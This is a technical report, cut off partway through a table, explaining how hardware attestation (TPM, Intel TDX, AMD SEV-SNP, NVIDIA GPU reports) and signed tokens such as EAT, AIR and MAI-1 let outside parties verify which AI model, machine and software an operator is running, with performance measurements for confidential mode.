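# Hardware attestation of AI inference platforms and signed tokens of model health

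## What is remote attestation, and who takes part in it?

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is using. The machine records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and signs the record with a key held in its hardware. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with any computer not known to be in a good state. The same procedure can apply to inference platforms, the servers that run trained AI models and answer requests. Some recent proposals would add a model health token, a signed statement of a running model's measured properties, the machine it runs on, and the time. There is no widely adopted standard for these tokens.

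Suppose an operator tells a regulator that its servers run a particular model, which an auditor has examined, on an approved type of machine. As proof, it hands over a log of the model's activity with digitally signed entries. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) works through a case like this. The signature on each entry shows only that the holder of a certain key wrote the log, not what kind of machine produced it. The operator could have swapped in another model or disabled a safety filter, and the log would still be well formed and correctly signed, because every field in it comes from the software whose condition is in doubt.

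Checking a program with another program on the same machine does not help much. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, point out that an attacker who can change a program may also have changed the operating system kernel beneath it and the startup firmware beneath that. A trustworthy check therefore has to start with something the attacker cannot rewrite.

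### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, the slightest change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches the SHA-256 hash of a given one. When a machine loads a component, such as firmware, a disk image or a file of model weights, it records the component's hash, which is called a measurement. The measurement identifies the component, but someone who has never seen the component can't tell from the hash whether it is safe.

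Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. The check does not reveal who holds the private key. A certificate identifies the holder with a signed statement that the public key belongs to a given person, company or device. Checking the certificate's signature requires another public key, which may have its own certificate, so certificates form chains. A chain ends at a trust anchor, a key that the checking party already holds and has decided to trust. In attestation, the trust anchor is usually a key of the company that made the hardware.

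### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory (ROM) starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system kernel, and the kernel starts applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a register that software cannot directly overwrite. On many machines, these registers belong to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the main processor.

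In the design that Sailer and colleagues describe, only two operations change a register. A reboot sets it back to zero. An "extend" combines its present value with a new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. Take a boot with three measured components: the bootloader, the kernel, and the application that loads the AI model. If their measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register ends at

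H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃)

A changed kernel gives a different m₂, which changes the value after the second step and therefore the starting value of the third. Swapping two components also changes the inputs. A simpler example with small numbers replaces the hash with the rule new = (10 × old + measurement) mod 97, where "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved components in this example have measurements 4, 7 and 2.

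| Boot | After first step | After second step | After third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 4, 7, 2 | 4 | 47 | 84 |
| Kernel changed: 4, 9, 2 | 4 | 49 | 7 |
| First two swapped: 7, 4, 2 | 7 | 74 | 63 |

The toy rule also has a weakness: once the changed kernel is running, it controls what goes to the register next. It can send 79 instead of the application's true measurement of 2, which brings the register to 84, the approved value. Nobody knows how to find such a number for a cryptographic hash. The kernel also cannot withdraw its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran. Sailer and colleagues observe that by the time a malicious component gains control, it is too late for it to hide.

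A wrong final value shows that something differs but not what, so the machine also logs the individual measurements. This log can be kept in ordinary storage. The checking party replays it through the update rule and compares the result with the register; if someone has edited the log, the two won't match. *Tree-formed Verification Data for Trusted Platforms* (2010) traces the method to Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's technique for securing audit logs on untrusted machines, simplified so that the hardware keeps only the last link of the chain.

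Real logs have far more than three entries. The log in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, from one Ubuntu machine, has 136 entries that went into registers. Measurements can cover settings as well as code. For example, the bootloader in systemd, the software that manages startup on many Linux systems, measures its own configuration file.

Measured boot records each component and lets it run, whereas secure boot halts the machine when a component fails a check. The *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM, allows a platform to enter any state, even an insecure one, provided it reports that state accurately. The practical reason is that remote parties have different requirements, and Sailer and colleagues warn that letting them dictate what a machine may boot would give them a way to put it out of service.

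Measurement has two limits that matter for AI servers. It describes a component only as it was when loaded, and an intact program can still mishandle a malicious request later. The chain also covers only what somebody chose to measure. If the application loads a weights file without hashing it, the register does not record which model is running, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments hash the weights.

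### Quotes and trusted execution environments

The registers are inside the machine, so a remote party needs a copy it can trust. A quote is a list of measurements signed by a key that the hardware protects. In the protocol Sailer and colleagues describe, the remote party, called the challenger, first sends a nonce, a random number used to show that the reply is not an old one. The TPM signs the register contents and the nonce with its attestation key, and the machine returns this quote with its measurement log. The challenger then checks the attestation key's certificate, the signature, and the nonce, and checks that the log matches the quoted registers. It examines the individual log entries and decides which to trust only after these checks.

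Under the TPM 2.0 specification, the attestation key can sign only digests that the TPM itself has computed, not outside data formatted to look like a quote. An operator with full control of the server's software therefore cannot forge a quote, only request one. In the signed log of the opening example, by contrast, the software that held the key also supplied the content.

Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange in which one register held a stand-in for the model's measurement. With a different stand-in, the quote still had a valid signature, but the check failed because the register no longer matched the recorded good value. An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce also failed. The TPM was a software emulator, so the experiment demonstrates the protocol but gives no evidence about how well real hardware resists an attacker.

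A TPM quote shows the challenger how a machine started, but it does not keep the operator, who administers the machine, out of the memory where the model later runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to do that. It is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine the processor protects, whose memory the operator should be unable to read or change. The hardware measures what is loaded into the TEE at launch and can sign a quote over the result. The workload is the software inside the TEE that loads the model, answers requests and signs tokens. The checking party has to recognise the workload but can ignore much of the operator's other software.

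### The roles and their messages

The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, also known as RFC 9334, gives names to everyone involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document. It supplies a vocabulary and a set of requirements, and leaves the actual protocols to other specifications. These are its main roles, with one way of filling them in the operator's case:

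| Role | What it does | In the operator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the Attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the processor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements expected of approved components | The auditor or the software's publisher |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | An independent appraisal service |
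| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator or a customer |

Evidence, typically a quote, is a set of claims, each a single named statement such as a measurement or a time. An endorsement is often a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. Endorsements must also cover the first stage of the boot chain. The ROM measures the bootloader, but nothing measures the ROM, so the Verifier relies on the manufacturer's statement about it. Components that must be trusted without being measured are called roots of trust.

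The Verifier compares the evidence with the reference values under a policy, which may require an exact match, a value within a range, or membership in an approved set. It then signs an attestation result, which can be a simple pass or fail or a more detailed set of claims that the relying party evaluates under its own policy. Evidence tends to be specific to one vendor's device, but the result can use common terms, so a relying party that trusts the Verifier's key does not need to understand every make of chip.

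Attestation results can reach a relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the Attester sends evidence to the Verifier, gets a result back, and presents it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the Attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the Verifier and waits for the result. The passport model allows the Attester to use one result with many relying parties, but the Attester may present that result some time after the Verifier appraised the evidence.

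Which party is the Attester and which is the Relying Party depends on the use case. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep its machine-learning model secret from the customers who buy its devices. The customer's device is the Attester, and the manufacturer's server is the Relying Party, which releases the model or its decryption key only after a successful appraisal. In the operator's case, the party with the model has to provide the proof instead.

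The Attester also contains two separate environments. The attesting environment measures the target environment and signs the evidence, and the target must be isolated enough from it that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. Measured boot meets this requirement layer by layer. The bootloader is first a target, measured by the ROM, and then measures the kernel. By that point, it can no longer alter the record of itself.

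Separating the roles between organisations also guards against an operator that vouches for its own software. If the operator supplies the reference values, it can approve any software, including a build with the safety filter removed, and the evidence will match. If it also runs the Verifier, it can issue a favourable result whatever the evidence contains. The signatures would be valid in both cases. Sokolov compares separated roles to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens, and the operator's own record to a logbook that the crew writes.

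The architecture allows this independence but does not require it. Birkholz and colleagues state that one entity may hold several roles at once, in any combination. A company could therefore follow RFC 9334 while acting as its own Verifier and reference value provider. A relying party needs to know who filled each role before it can judge how much to trust a result. Even if every role is filled by an independent party, the relying party still depends on the hardware maker's endorsement. Sokolov concedes that attestation changes whom one has to trust but does not remove the need for trust.

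### From security chips to GPUs

Attestation is older than these terms. The IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor, could attest to each layer of its software, though it ran only one application at a time. The Trusted Computing Group formed in spring 2003 to put roots of trust into ordinary computers, and took over the specifications of an earlier alliance. The following year Sailer and colleagues at IBM, who count the 4758 among their forerunners, extended measurement from the boot sequence to the programs that a Linux system loads while running. Their implementation took about 4,000 lines of code. A typical web server accumulated around 250 measurements, few enough for a remote party to check one by one.

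The TPM became an international standard in 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* page. The version history in the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* runs from March 2013 to March 2026. The move to TPM 2.0 also brought a stronger hash into common use. The open-source firmware project coreboot uses SHA-1 with TPM 1.2 and SHA-256 with TPM 2.0, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation.

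Processor makers later built protected regions into the main processor. Enclaves, such as those of Intel's SGX, isolate a single program, and their quotes cover that program instead of the whole machine's boot history. Confidential virtual machines extended the protection to an entire guest operating system, so existing software needs less modification to run inside. But large AI models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the main processor. GPUs with confidential-computing features can now attest to their own state, so the proof for an AI server has to combine evidence from more than one chip.

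## How does a server with AI chips prove what it is running?

For example, an operator might own and administer a server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. A developer wants to run its model there without letting the operator copy the weights, and customers want to know what software will handle their requests. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine (the guest), and the operator's own software (the host) runs outside it. Before the first request arrives, the processor signs a report about the guest, each GPU signs a report about itself, and a key service acting for the developer releases the key to the weights only if both kinds of report pass.

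### What the processor records

When the server powers on, it starts the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines. The proof does not rely on any of these, because the design assumes an attacker may control the host. On this server, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide the protection. The central part of TDX is the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, between the hypervisor and the guest virtual machine.

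The hypervisor still starts the guest. It passes the module the first pages of the guest's memory, which usually contain virtual firmware, and the module hashes them as they arrive. Once the hypervisor signals that the guest is complete, the module locks the result in a register called MRTD, for "measurement of the trust domain". If the operator substitutes other firmware, the guest may well start, but its MRTD will be different.

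MRTD identifies only the first program in the guest. Four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover the later stages. They start at zero and change only through the same extend operation that a TPM uses, here with the SHA-384 hash function. In a common layout, RTMR0 covers the virtual firmware's settings, RTMR1 the bootloader or kernel, and RTMR2 the kernel's command line and initial file system. RTMR3 is free for software in the guest to use.

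The command line can include a hash of the guest's disk image, in which case RTMR2 also covers the inference software on that disk. The weights are often loaded later as separate files, so a program in the guest has to hash them and either extend RTMR3 with the hash or report it another way.

When software in the guest requests a report, it fills in a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA. The processor copies these bytes into the report without interpreting them. They can hold a nonce, the hash of a document, or the hash of a public key. The report proves only that the bytes came from inside this guest, so whether they are true depends on the software that supplied them.

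*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a report becomes a quote. The processor first computes a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key, over the measurements and REPORTDATA. A remote party cannot check this code because the key never leaves the processor. The report therefore goes to the quoting enclave, an Intel program in a separate protected region of the same machine. The enclave checks the code and signs the contents with a key that a certificate chain links to Intel. The operator's hypervisor carries the report to the enclave, but the check would fail if the report were changed on the way.

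A quote also gives the security version of the TDX module and shows whether the guest runs in debug mode. Debug mode lets the host read the guest's memory, so a Verifier that compared only the five measurement registers would accept a guest with no secrecy.

AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, relies on a small security processor on the same chip as the main processor. It hashes the guest's initial memory into a single launch measurement. When the guest requests a report, the security processor adds 64 bytes supplied by the guest and usually signs the report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware version. SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the four RTMRs, so whoever builds the guest has to measure the later stages another way, for example by placing hashes of the kernel and command line in the measured firmware, or by running a virtual TPM inside the guest.

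Amazon Web Services' Nitro Enclaves isolate a workload using Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware. The signed attestation document includes hashes of the whole enclave image (PCR0), the kernel and boot files (PCR1) and the application (PCR2). The certificate chain ends at Amazon, so the company that runs the cloud also vouches for the machine. The attestation therefore helps a customer who distrusts the business renting the servers from Amazon much more than one who distrusts Amazon itself. *AIR v1* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft for signed records of single inferences, defines measurement profiles only for Nitro Enclaves and TDX.

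### What the GPU signs

The processor's quote does not cover the GPUs. NVIDIA keeps many details of the GPUs' confidential mode private. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest outside account. It traces the mode on the H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation and the first with a commercial version of the feature. Blackwell GPUs work on the same basis. According to a 2026 NVIDIA blog post, the factory fuses a private signing key into each GPU, and the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

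A GPU contains several small processors that manage and secure it. On the H100 they start in sequence, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before letting it run. The GPU also measures the firmware and combines the measurements with a secret fused into the chip to produce an attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The GPU's permanent identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root.

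To check the GPU, a program in the guest first retrieves this chain of five certificates. The driver supplies some of them and might be compromised, so the program replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been withdrawn, then requests the attestation report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also has a block that identifies the driver and the GPU's startup firmware.

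The program checks these records against NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests, which are signed files that list the permitted measurements for each driver and firmware version. It downloads the manifests for the versions in the report, verifies their signatures and compares the records one by one. The check fails if any record doesn't match.

NVIDIA also offers this verification as a service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). It receives the GPU's evidence, compares it with the manifests and returns a signed token, so a relying party does not have to parse the raw report. Intel (2026) publishes a sample token from a system with Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, the token lists a device identifier, the nonce, the driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements matched, secure boot was on and debugging was off. Another field gives a single pass or fail result for all the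 GPUs. The token shows that a genuine GPU started with approved firmware, but it does not identify the model, and it would be the same whatever weights the guest loaded next.

Data moving between the two chips must also be protected, because an attacker on the host can watch or alter traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards. At startup, the guest's driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different channels and directions (44 keys on the H100). The sender encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The receiver copies it out and decrypts it. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, where a firewall blocks the host's access.

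Gu and colleagues found that the H100's encryption hid the contents of control messages but left most of their metadata readable, and that an attacker could alter this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop messages. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They did not test Blackwell.

After a GPU passes attestation, the guest must still switch it to a ready state. According to an operations guide from NVIDIA, if software sets that state back to zero, the driver fails to load and only resetting the whole virtual machine fixes it.

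### Why the two kinds of evidence belong together

The processor's quote and the GPU's report are each incomplete without the other. Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because the guest prepares the data, configures the GPU and holds the keys for the link. Even a perfect GPU report is of little use if the operator can read the guest's memory. The processor's quote would be the same whether the guest sent its data to a confidential GPU or an ordinary one.

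A valid processor report and a valid GPU report do not necessarily come from the same server. An operator could run altered software in the guest, attach an ordinary GPU, and present a report requested from a genuine Blackwell GPU elsewhere. A shared nonce would show that both reports were recent, but not that the two chips were connected. The evidence for that connection comes from the guest's software. If the processor's quote shows an approved program, and that program is known to fetch the GPU's report over its own link to the GPU and to refuse a GPU that fails verification, a relying party can infer that the approved GPU is the one in use.

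Chantasantitam and colleagues link the CPU's and GPU's attestations in a prototype that runs on TDX with an H100. The guest obtains a token from the GPU and includes it among the measurements that go into REPORTDATA. Intel's signature then covers a commitment to the GPU's evidence, so nobody can replace the CPU's or the GPU's evidence without invalidating the quote. Their threat model excludes attackers who physically swap GPUs.

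Intel Trust Authority combines the evidence at the Verifier instead. A client in the guest collects the TDX quote and the reports of up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and returns one token containing NVIDIA's verdict. If NRAS is unavailable, the relying party gets no token. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU evidence, but it still fetches the reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA therefore endorses the GPU, supplies its reference values and, in most arrangements, appraises it as well, though it does not operate the server being examined.

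The sources disagree about whether AMD platforms have a composite attestation service, which checks evidence from both the processor and the GPUs. *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026), an independent author's draft specification from February, says that none exists. Intel describes its own composite service for TDX only, which is consistent with that. But NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated system in which each server has two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. In that system, the security company Fortanix checks both the processor's and the GPUs' evidence before it releases a model key.

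NVIDIA's *Attestation* also describes an open-source route, in which guests in its container system send both kinds of evidence to Trustee, a verifier and key broker that uses NRAS for the GPU part by default. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that system list both AMD and Intel processors, and its *Early Access* page for a previous version lists only AMD as supported, with Intel's TDX still to come. Composite attestation is therefore available on AMD systems, and Fields's statement is not currently accurate.

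NVIDIA's blog post describes NRAS itself as verifying the GPU report together with SEV-SNP or TDX measurements, but the more detailed workflows give it a narrower role. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a separate attestation service evaluates the combined evidence and delegates the GPU part to NRAS. For an AMD server, it is safest to assume that another party has to combine the CPU and GPU evidence.

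There is no agreed format for the joint result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for TDX with confidential GPUs. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, September 2026) proposes that one component, the lead attester, sign its own measurements together with hashes of the evidence from other devices. Both are Internet-Drafts, not finished standards.

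### Releasing the key to the weights

So far the server has produced evidence, but nothing has happened to an operator whose evidence is bad. Attestation-gated key release supplies the consequence. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, and the operator can store and copy the file but not use it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence:

1. The developer builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights, and stores the decryption key in a key management service with a policy for its release.
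2. The operator configures the server and starts the guest from the developer's image.
3. The Verifier sends a fresh nonce. A program in the guest collects the processor's quote, the GPU evidence and the guest's measurements, all tied to that nonce.
4. The Verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and policy.
5. A key broker confirms the Verifier's result and the requester's identity, and sends the key into the guest over a secure channel.
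6. The guest decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the inference service begins to accept requests.

The Verifier should reject evidence that is old or that shows unexpected firmware or guest measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates or unapproved GPU states. In each case the developer withholds the key, so the server cannot run the model.

The secure channel in step 5 has to end inside the guest that passed the check. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, shows one way to arrange this. In its example, the workload creates a key pair, keeps the private key and submits the public key when it requests its attestation token. The broker encrypts its reply so that only this private key can decrypt it. The broker and the key management service behind it apply separate policies, and the request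 has to satisfy both. The example uses a small TDX machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and covers no GPU evidence, so it illustrates the release step but not the complete check of an AI server.

Key release protects the weights only if the image that the developer approves is secure. The guest in NVIDIA's validated AMD system has SSH and other remote login disabled. If the developer approved an image with remote login enabled, its measurements would be just as stable and the key service would still release the key, but an operator with a password could then log in and copy the weights. NVIDIA makes the model provider responsible for hardening the image. Its zero-trust post also treats application vulnerabilities and an operator turning off the workload as out of scope.

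A successful key release confirms to the developer that an approved guest received the key. A customer who wants to know which model is answering can't tell from this whether the guest then loaded the weights it decrypts and no others. The customer has to know what the approved software does with the key, or get a hash of the loaded weights from the workload itself.

### Connections between GPUs

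Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On a B300 server, a Blackwell system with eight GPUs, this traffic passes through NVSwitch chips. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up the switches before the guest starts and can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different tenants.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this arrangement and found that a tenant can verify its TDX quote, each GPU's report and confidential mode, and the state of the connections as seen from inside the guest. The tenant cannot verify which Fabric Manager program ran on the host, how the operator configured it, or what routing tables it wrote to the switches. Those tables determine where traffic between GPUs can go, and the tenant has to rely on the operator's account of them.

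No one has demonstrated an attack that uses this gap. When Yin and Wang ran two tenants at once with two GPUs each, each tenant saw only its own pair. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic in this mode, which should limit what a wrong route could reveal. Still, eight valid GPU reports prove only the condition of the eight chips, not how the host has connected them. A guest with one GPU on an ordinary PCIe connection does not have this dependency. Hopper avoided sharing the switches by assigning the whole group of GPUs to one tenant.

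In May 2026, Yin and Wang suggested running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and signing the routing state. The format that Sun and colleagues proposed in September might carry evidence about the switches, but some component would first have to produce that evidence.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication. Sustained copying from the guest to the GPU fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that sending the GPU one task took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. Such delays have little effect on a workload that gives the GPU large tasks, but they add up when a workload sends many small ones.

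The results below compare throughput with confidential mode on and off. All come from TDX systems.

| Source | Model and GPUs | Load and settings | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B, B300 | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B-FP8, one B300 | 128 requests at once, default scheduling | 21.5% |
| Yin and Wang | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, B300 | Sustained generation | 27.6% |
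| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | 16 to 64 at once, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | 1 to 32 at once, patched software | At most 0.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | 32 at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 at once, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 at once, 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% |
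| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8, B300 | 4 to 256 at once, 1,024 in, 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8, B300 | 4 to 256 at once, 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% |

The largest differences in slowdown come from software. Programs that serve language models normally copy each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, this copy holds up the program that schedules the work, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread, which together with other changes removed nearly all of the slowdown on a single GPU. Yin and Wang changed one scheduling setting and raised Qwen3.6-27B's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. With several GPUs, a further slowdown remains because NVLink traffic must also be encrypted. For MiniMax-M2.7, the GPUs exchange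 the most data while processing the prompt, so this slowdown is proportionally smaller when answers are longer.

NVIDIA's blog post describes performance as "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to normal. In its table, two of the fourteen settings reached 98% of normal throughput, and the average loss across all fourteen was about 3.9%. The 98% figure fairly describes favourable cases on well-tuned software, but an operator who switches on confidential mode under an unmodified serving program should expect much worse performance. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 numbers are single runs, so the large gaps in them are more reliable than the small ones. All three sources come from companies with a business interest in confidential computing.

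Startup can slow down more than steady operation. In Yin and Wang's tests, loading GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 took 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with one they designed around the slow link. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation. NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at startup and adds nothing to individual requests, which is true when it is used for key release. A health token that required new hardware evidence every few minutes would repeat attestation throughout the day, and these benchmarks do not include that added time.

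## What does a token that names a model, a machine and a time contain?

A server's quote and GPU reports identify its firmware and inference program, but not the weights the program loads afterwards. An operator could start the same approved program twice with different weights and get identical launch measurements.

To name the model, the approved program has to hash the weights and get the hash signed. It can record the hash in a runtime register that the next quote covers, or sign the hash with its own key, provided that a quote ties the key to the TEE. Both methods depend on the Verifier recognising the program, because unmeasured code could report the approved model's hash while loading another model, and the signature would still be valid.

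### Hashing the weights

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes such a system, built on a TDX server with an H100 GPU. One attestation covers the hash of the code, and a separate "model measurement" covers the hash of the weights. Hashing took 58.4 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59.1 for OLMo-2-7B and 65.1 for gemma-2-9b, or roughly 7 to 8 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 50 minutes.

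The program hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later request. *KNOX* (2026), a design for testing generative models under regulatory rules, also hashes the weights once per run, and it hashes each input and output once per call. Signing the later records adds little running time. In one of Duddu and He's applications, it added 0.07% to 0.13% with a new hardware quote for each record, and 0.003% to 0.005% with a key that the hardware had attested once.

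For models too large to hash in one pass, Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a Merkle tree. The program hashes each layer of the model separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four layers with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄))

A change to any layer changes the root, and several processors can hash different layers at the same time. A Verifier can also check the third layer alone if it has that layer's weights, h₄, and H(h₁ || h₂).

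The program must hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashed a file on disk and then read the file again to load it, the host, which controls the disk, could swap the file between the two reads. Duddu and He avoid this problem for their input data by hashing the copy already in protected memory. When data is too large to keep there, their program checks the data against the recorded hash on every read. A loader could treat weights the same way.

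A hash also identifies a model only if the reader has a reference value to compare it with. Anyone can compute that value for an open model from the published files, but customers of a proprietary model cannot. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing fine-tuning and inference, therefore assumes that the provider publishes a hash of the base model in advance. A customer can then tell whether the provider is still using that model, but learns nothing else about it.

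### The standard container

The model's hash, the evidence about the machine and the time need a common format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) is the Internet standard for attestation claims. It defines the token as a signed set of claims, each of which pairs a name or number with a value. The token can use JSON, a readable text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. The claims in the standard's simplest example are a nonce, a device serial number, a manufacturer's number, a software name and a software version.

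The standard defines claims that many kinds of device can use, such as debug status, number of boots and software measurements. Another claim reports the result of comparing measurements with their reference values, which can be success, failure, not run or absent. A token can contain other tokens as submodules, which suits a server with several chips. Submodules do not inherit claims, so a claim that debugging is off on the server does not cover its GPUs.

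None of these claims is mandatory or specific to AI models. Each use needs a profile, a document that specifies the required claims, the encoding, the signature algorithm and how to show that a token is fresh. Lundblade and colleagues allow anyone to write a profile without registering it or taking it through the standards process. A vendor can therefore correctly call its token an EAT even if the token contains nothing a customer wants to know about the model.

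### AIR: one receipt for each answer

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a profile for AI inference in which the workload signs a receipt after each request. The July 2026 revision has 16 required claims and two optional ones.

| Group | Claims | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Model | model_id, model_version, model_hash, model_hash_scheme (optional) | Two text labels, a SHA-256 hash, and the method used to compute it |
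| Request and answer | request_hash, response_hash | A SHA-256 hash of each |
| Machine | attestation_doc_hash, enclave_measurements | A hash of the quote, and register values copied from it |
| Time and order | iat, cti, sequence_number, eat_nonce (optional) | Time of completion, unique receipt number, position in the session, and the checking party's nonce |
| Operation | execution_time_ms, memory_peak_mb, policy_version, security_mode | Running time, memory use, and two labels for the configuration |
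| Format | iss, eat_profile | The issuer's name and the AIR profile's address |

The operator chooses the two text labels, so only model_hash can identify the model to an outsider. AIR allows three ways to compute it: from a single weights file, from several weights files joined in filename order, or from a manifest that lists a hash for each file. Only a manifest can also cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, so two servers with the same weights but different tokenizers would have the same hash under the first two methods. If the receipt omits the method, a Verifier can still compare the hash with a known value but can't recompute it from the files.

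A client that kept its request and the answer can recompute both hashes. A match shows that the workload signed a record of those exact bytes, but does not prove that the model produced the answer or received the request unchanged. The hashes can also reveal short or predictable messages. Someone who knows that the answer was either "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the message before hashing prevents this, but then only people who have that value can check the hash.

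The machine claims take more work to verify. The receipt contains only a hash of the quote, which helps keep the receipt under one kilobyte, so the Verifier must get the quote separately. The workload copies the register values into the receipt, and the Verifier must compare each one with the quote. On TDX, AIR requires MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 but makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, although they often identify the application. To establish which program signed the receipt, the Verifier must therefore require the registers that identify it. AIR covers no GPU evidence, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode.

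The completion time comes from the workload's own clock, and the nonce is optional. The workload signs all the claims with an Ed25519 key. The signature reveals any later change to a claim, but it connects the receipt to the machine only if a quote covers the key.

Some required claims provide little evidence. Tsyrulnikov's example of a valid receipt, for the small model minilm-l6-v2, lists a running time of 77 milliseconds and a peak memory use of 0 megabytes. The receipt passes every check because AIR treats both numbers as informational.

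A Verifier must reject any AIR receipt with a claim that AIR does not define, so health metrics would need a new profile. AIR is still a proposal by one person. His company, Cyntrisec, has produced receipts on Nitro Enclaves and on TDX machines in Google's cloud, one of them with an H100. Only its Nitro version enforces the full link between a receipt and the hardware. *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR*, an intellectual property disclosure he filed in March 2026, names him as patent holder or applicant, so other companies may need a licence. Competing proposals include Sharif's and *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft.

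### MAI-1: four blocks and a decision receipt

MAI-1, the independent specification by Fields, comes closer to a model health token. A checking party sends a nonce to a fixed address on the server and gets back a signed EAT with four blocks:

| Block | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Platform | Device and manufacturer identifiers, the type of TEE, the full hardware quote, firmware measurements, and GPU evidence where applicable |
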